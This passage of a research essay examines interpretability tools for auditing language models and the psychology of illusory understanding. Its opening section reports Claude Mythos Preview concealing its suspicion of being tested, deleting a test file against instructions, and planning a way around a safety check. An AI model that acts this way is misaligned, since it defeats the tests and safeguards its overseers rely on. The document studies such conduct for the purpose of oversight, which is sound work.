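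It is harder to check whether Claude suspects that it is being tested. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs of this suspicion, and in most of those cases Claude didn't mention it. In ordinary coding sessions, the verbalizer found unspoken signs in only seven of about 2,700 turns. This difference is expected if the method works, but a verbalizer that simply responded to strange or dramatic scenarios would produce much the same result, because tests contain more of them.

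Verbal and feature-based readouts sometimes disagree. Claude once deleted a test file after being told not to modify any. On about a tenth of the tokens in the transcript, the verbalizer's text mentioned a grader who might check the work, but no SAE feature for graders was active. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here because the claim came up so often, and suspects that the SAE was too small to have such a feature. That is plausible, but the instructions had mentioned a reward for passing the tests, so the verbalizer's text could also have been an elaboration on the situation. In another case, features for secrecy and breaking rules were active while Claude planned a way around a safety check, but the verbalizer's text suggested that Claude considered its plan legitimate. A reader who saw only the features would have formed a different idea of Claude's motives from one who saw only the text.

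A dashboard shows the example texts behind its label, so a reader can look for exceptions. A verbalizer gives a conclusion without the evidence for it, but it can describe a combination of ideas that has no single feature or picture.

Most of the evidence so far that this advantage matters in an audit comes from tests with AI agents. In AuditBench, activation oracles were one of the two strongest internal tools, though they did worse than the best prompting methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had agents investigate the model from Anthropic's 2025 auditing game. Agents with a verbalizer found the root cause of the model's behavior more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without the training data. None of these studies compared people using a verbalizer with people using a dashboard or a graph, so whether words help human overseers more than pictures remains untested.

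## Why do misleading pictures convince people, and what reduces the error?

Some misleading displays do harm only because readers cannot check them. But in several of the experiments so far, people also became more confident or trusting than their accuracy justified. They were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, even though those descriptions agreed least with one another. People who watched videos about transformers rated their understanding as highly as people who used a website, but scored lower. Psychologists have studied the likely causes for decades, mostly in experiments about household devices and brain scans, and a few researchers have repeated this work with explanations of AI.

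### Overestimating how well we understand

Most people think they know how a zipper works until they have to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a can opener. For four of the items, they explained in writing, step by step, how each worked, answered a question that required understanding it, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after writing their explanations.

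People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, movie plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Researchers have since found the illusion in children and in adult experts. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) discusses the view that scientists may not differ much from laypeople in this respect.

Rozenblit and Keil suggested several causes. People overestimate how much they will remember of what they see. They mistake knowing the names of a system's parts for knowing how the parts work. A good explanation has no obvious end point, so people can't easily tell when their own is incomplete. Few people get much practice at explaining things. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may feel they know whatever they can easily look up.

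An attribution graph could easily lead readers to mistake knowing the names of a model's parts for knowing how they work. Someone who has read the Dallas graph can name the "Texas" and "say a capital" groups and describe the arrows between them, but may not notice that they don't know how the model recognized Dallas as a city in Texas.

The wording of a question can also affect how well people think they understand. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can mean either how to use something or how its mechanism works. People may answer the first question, which is easier, and they rate their understanding lower when the wording makes clear that the question is about the mechanism. A survey that asks chatbot users whether they understand how the model works may therefore measure whether they know how to use it.

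*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the illusion occurs with explanations of AI. The program in the study predicted a borrower's risk of missing a loan payment. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with inputs that raised the predicted risk in red and inputs that lowered it in blue. The colors came from Shapley values, which divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. For example, the average risk was 32%, and having three or more dependents lowered one borrower's predicted risk by 7 percentage points.

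In the larger of two studies, 107 crowd workers rated their understanding five times.

| Time of rating | Average, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| After studying the predictions alone | 4.33 |
| After studying the colored table | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 4.61 |
| After taking a test | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 |

In the test, people placed six borrowers' predicted risks in one of five ranges, and twice picked the riskiest or safest of three borrowers. Someone who guessed would expect to get

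6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3 ≈ 1.87

questions right out of eight. The crowd workers averaged 2.66. Yet their average rating was above 4, the level at which people were supposed to know how important each input was relative to the others.

The crowd workers' ratings did not fall significantly after either writing an explanation or taking the test. In the smaller study, a moderator supervised 40 people by video call, and their average rating fell from 4.60 to 3.95 after they wrote an explanation. They spent about 11 minutes writing, compared with 7 for the crowd workers, so explaining may reduce the illusion only when people put effort into it.

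The colored table probably wasn't the main cause of the crowd workers' overconfidence, because they had already rated themselves at 4.33 without it. Everyone saw the table after the plain predictions, so extra time with the data could account for some of the increase to 4.75. Almost anyone would lower a self-rating after learning that they had failed most of a test. The study shows that people can have the illusion with this kind of explanation, but not how much of the illusion the explanation causes.

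A lower self-rating doesn't necessarily mean that someone has found a particular gap in their knowledge. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also lowers people's ratings of their own understanding, so explaining may make people more modest about their knowledge in general.

### The brain-image debate

*Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2007) seemed to show that a picture of a hidden mechanism, in this case the brain, is persuasive in itself. In the experiment, 156 students each read three short articles about invented studies, one with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with no picture. One article claimed that watching television improves math skills, because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. Students rated from 1 to 4 whether the reasoning in each article made sense, and they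 gave articles with brain images the highest ratings.

The image added no information to the text, and McCabe and Castel call the image and the graph "informationally equivalent", the term Larkin and Simon used for diagrams and sentences. In a second experiment, brain images were also more convincing than colorful maps of brain activity that didn't look like brains, though the difference was significant only in a one-sided test. In a third, 108 students were more likely to accept a real news article's conclusion that brain scans can serve as lie detectors when the article included a brain image. The three effect sizes were 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40, which are conventionally considered small to medium.

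The finding became famous, but other researchers had trouble repeating it. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, ran the third experiment ten more times with a total of 1,971 people. Only one of the ten produced a significant effect. When they combined their results with the original data, the image raised agreement by 0.07 points on the four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with the original estimate of 0.26.

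Michael and colleagues suggest that a brain scan may be no more helpful than an ink blot to someone who doesn't know what the frontal lobes are. A picture that explains a bicycle pump makes the text easier to understand, and people often take ease as a sign of truth. A technical image they can't relate to anything they know shouldn't have this effect. If that is right, an attribution graph might persuade people who partly understand it more than people who don't understand it at all. Another possibility is that the article's text had already persuaded readers.

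Words about the brain do seem to persuade people. In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with bad explanations of psychological phenomena when the explanations included irrelevant neuroscience. Michael and colleagues repeated this experiment five times and combined their results with the original. They estimated an effect of 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, which is about 7% of the scale's range, compared with about 2% for the brain image.

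A later analysis of 60 experiments, *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2023), also found stronger effects for text than for images. Neuroscience information slightly to moderately increased people's satisfaction and sense of understanding, but didn't change what they actually understood.

Researchers shouldn't assume that every picture of a model's internals will make people overconfident. The labels may be more persuasive than the picture. A feature called "strategic manipulation" sounds like a diagnosis however it is displayed. An experiment could separate the two effects by showing some people a graph with its usual labels and others the same graph with neutral codes in place of the labels, along with the example texts for each feature.

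### Trust and agreement without better judgment

People can also respond to the presence of an explanation, whatever it contains. Psychologists had found that people are more likely to grant a request that comes with a reason, even an empty one. In 2019, Eiband and colleagues tested whether explanations from a nutrition advice program have a similar effect. Three groups, 30 people in total, saw real explanations, empty ones or none. Those who saw empty explanations reported levels of trust similar to those who saw real ones.

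The study had about ten people in each group, too few to establish that the two kinds of explanation are equally convincing. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* found that neither kind raised trust, so explanations don't reliably have that effect.

Professional experience doesn't reliably keep people from being misled. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about two popular interpretability tools whose output is largely plots. According to Chromik and colleagues' summary of the results, even data scientists and engineers took the plots at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems in the data or the model. The plots seem to have encouraged quick judgments instead of the careful analysis the task required.

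Bansal and colleagues found a related problem in 2021, in the experiments on product reviews that Guo and colleagues later reanalyzed. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. To see what this does to accuracy on yes-or-no questions, let q be the share of cases in which the AI is right. If an explanation raises agreement by r points when the AI is right and by w points when it is wrong, then

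change in accuracy = q × r − (1 − q) × w.

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and an explanation raises people's agreement with it by 5 percentage points both when it is right and when it is wrong. Their accuracy then improves by 4 − 1 = 3 points, although they are no better at judging when to trust the AI and now catch fewer of its mistakes. The explanation might look useful in a company's average results, but it is harmful for an overseer whose job is to catch those mistakes.

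### The dead salmon

Sometimes a display convinces people even though the method behind it would find a pattern in almost anything. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 10,000 tests on pure noise produce about 500 false positives.

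*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the study of neural networks has the same problem. Researchers have obtained plausible saliency maps, SAE features and circuits from networks with random weights, which can't have learned anything. The proposed remedy is to test every finding against a stated alternative, such as "a random network would give the same result". A researcher applies the same method to many randomized copies of the network and calculates

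p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of copies).

If none of 20 copies matches the real network, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

The paper illustrates this with probes, the classifiers behind TalkTuner's readings. Each test used 100 randomized copies.

| What the probe had to detect | Better than guessing? | Better than the randomized copies? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a movie review was positive, in BERT | In every layer | In no layer |
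| Each word's part of speech, in BERT | Yes | Only in the middle layers |
| Where a place is on the map, in Pythia-160M | Yes | In the final layers |

A random network can pass the first comparison because it still processes a word such as "terrible" in a similar way each time, and a probe can learn to recognize the result. The trained BERT's activations contain information about whether a review is positive, but the probe's accuracy is no evidence that BERT computed it. A chart of that accuracy by layer could easily lead readers to think it did.

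The choice of comparison also matters. In the map test, the randomized copies kept Pythia's learned numbers for each word, and only the later calculations were random. Those initial numbers alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. The trained layers raised that figure slightly, while random layers lowered it to about 38%. By this comparison, the trained layers account for a small part of the model's apparent knowledge of geography.

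A control can also show that a finding is partly real. Abdelhalim and colleagues used BERT's representations of words to predict people's ratings of the words' properties. In one dataset, predictions correlated with ratings at 0.74, compared with 0.30 for shuffled ratings and 0.01 for random numbers. They write that shuffled data did nearly as well as the original, but their figures show a large gap. The method clearly inflates its scores, but the correlation with shuffled ratings is too low to fully explain the original result.

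Beating a random network also doesn't rule out rival explanations like those for the XOR network. The paper's example is a network that copies its input to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Each component still reproduces every answer when the other is disabled.

A further intervention shows that the diagram containing only A is incomplete. If a researcher sets A to 0 and leaves B alone when the input is 1, the diagram predicts an output of 0, but the network still outputs 1.

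These tests concern the network, and the paper excludes studies of what people understand, so a display could pass them all and still mislead its readers.

### Remedies and where researchers have tried them

The causes suggest several remedies, but most of the evidence comes from other kinds of task.

| Remedy | Closest evidence from people | Tests on displays of a language model's internals |
|---|---|---|
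| Predict before seeing the display | Apartment prices and nutrition decisions | None found, apart from observations of three experts |
| Mix in displays from random models | Annotators looking for patterns in sentences | None found |
| Show counterexamples | Photographs that leave a unit inactive | None found |
| Mark what is unexplained | Warnings and criticism in other tasks | None found |
| Let people intervene | Skin images and Blackjack | One trial, which tested general knowledge |

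### Making a prediction first

The best-supported remedy is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. In the apartment experiments, seeing the formula did no harm when people wrote down an estimate first.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested a broader version in 2021 with 199 people. Their approach, which they call cognitive forcing, changes the interface to interrupt quick judgments. One design asked people to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. Taken together, these designs reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions more than ordinary explanations did.

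People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that chooses its tools by user satisfaction would probably reject those designs. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others, so they may do the least for the people who most need help.

The equivalent for a feature dashboard would be to hide the label until the reader has written a guess. This might have helped the DECODE expert who read labels first. But if each guess takes 30 seconds, an auditor who reads 1,000 dashboards will spend more than eight hours guessing.

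Heck (2026) recommends in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that researchers preregister their studies, which means recording a hypothesis and the plan for testing it before looking at the results. Few AI researchers do this. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that the field describes models in great detail after training but rarely predicts beforehand what they will do. Before opening an attribution graph, a researcher could write down which groups of features they expect to find and what result would change their mind.

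### Random models as decoys

Readers could also use randomized models to check their own judgment. Suppose a tool shows 20 unlabeled sets of top texts, one for a real feature and 19 from a randomized model, and readers try to pick the real set. A reader who can't see any difference has a 1-in-20 chance of picking it. If readers do no better than that, any pattern they see in the real texts is weak evidence of what the model learned.

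People may often fail to spot misleading displays. When annotators looked at the sentences that most strongly activated parts of BERT, they found patterns as often for random directions as for neurons. The experiment didn't test ways to reduce this error. Practice with decoys might make readers more careful, or it might only make them distrust all displays, including accurate ones.

The statistical version takes little compute for simple probes. It takes more for SAEs and transcoders, because engineers have to train a new one on each randomized model. Also, a reader who picks out the real display shows only that it differs from the decoys, and could still describe the feature wrongly.

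### Counterexamples and visible gaps

A counterexample is a case that fits the obvious interpretation but has a different result, such as the word "short" for the "starts with S" feature. Some participants in the GoogLeNet experiments found weakly activating photographs useful, but counterexamples should be more informative.

The loan study suggests how counterexamples might affect confidence. Crowd workers lowered their self-ratings by about a point when they saw their own predictions beside the program's, and nothing else in the study affected them as much. Chromik and colleagues didn't test the workers again afterwards, so it isn't clear whether their predictions also improved.

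Designers can also mark what a display leaves out. Attribution graphs already do this with error nodes, and a simplified diagram could state what share of the model's behavior it accounts for. Readers may overlook these marks, though. The warning in the apartment experiments worked well, but it directed people to exactly where they should look, which a general statement that a graph is incomplete does not do.

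The brain-image studies give mixed evidence on whether written caveats help. In McCabe and Castel's third experiment, half the students read an extra paragraph in which a researcher criticized the article's conclusion. The criticism lowered ratings of the article's title, "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals", from 2.41 to 2.07, but it did not significantly change agreement that scans can work as lie detectors.

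The replications by Michael and colleagues suggest that criticism can affect agreement more than a brain image does. Among people recruited through the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk who saw no brain image, average agreement was 2.92 in the experiments without the criticism and 2.62 in those with it. That difference of 0.30 is about four times the estimated effect of the image. These were separate experiments, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, a specific objection in the text next to a graph may help readers more than making the graph less attractive.

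### Letting people intervene

Some displays let readers change an internal value and see what happens, which should quickly expose a wrong idea. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested this with concept bottleneck models. These image models first estimate whether human-named concepts are present, such as "plaque" or "scale" on a patch of skin, and then calculate their answer from those estimates. A user can change an estimate with a slider and see whether the answer changes.

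Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged ten photographs of skin, with the model as a second opinion. The model was correct on 70% of the photographs. All 12 had sliders, and seven used them, in 32 of the 120 cases.

| | Cases without an intervention | Cases with one |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model's first answer | 81.8% | 65.6% |
| Difference from the model's 70% accuracy | about 12 points above | about 4 points below |

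Furby and colleagues conclude that doctors trusted the model too much when they didn't intervene, and that intervening brought their trust closer to its real accuracy. But the doctors chose when to use the sliders, and may have used them because they already doubted the answer. The model may also have been wrong more often in those 32 cases, which would make the 70% figure the wrong comparison. The difference was significant (p = 0.03, one-sided), but the 120 judgments came from only 12 people. To find out whether sliders improve trust, researchers would have to give them to a random half of the doctors.

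In cases where doctors intervened by changing the sliders, they agreed with the model's first answer 65.6% of the time, and with its final answer equally often. Agreement rose to 78.1% when the researchers counted a match with any of the model's answers, which gave the doctors more chances to agree. Doctors who intervened were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't, so there is no sign that intervening improved their diagnoses.

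The sliders did show something that a list of concepts alone would not have, which is that changing a concept usually left the model's diagnosis the same. Of the doctors' 93 changes, 44 switched a concept between present and absent, but only 14 changed the diagnosis. In earlier automated tests, replacing wrong concepts with correct ones had made such models more accurate. When people made the corrections, the concepts usually became more accurate but the model's answers mostly did not. Furby and colleagues suspect that the model weighted the concepts differently than the doctors would have.

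The opposite happened with laypeople in a second study. The 104 participants played Blackjack with suggestions from a model that was either 99% or 81% accurate, and 52 of them had sliders. When someone intervened, agreement with the model rose from 76.7% for its first suggestion to 83.3% for its last. People who intervened did not choose significantly better moves, although more agreement should have helped them, at least with the better model. Just seeing the model's concepts did help people choose better moves than seeing only its suggestion (p = 0.042, one-sided).

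The PatchLens trial is the closest test for displays of a language model's internals. It measured only general knowledge and found no advantage for people who could intervene.

Furby and colleagues think the doctors and the Blackjack players differed because the doctors knew enough to use the model purely as a second opinion, while players who were unsure of the right move may have followed it. Many people who oversee language models will be in the players' position. They can suppress a feature and watch the answer change, but they may not know independently what should have happened.
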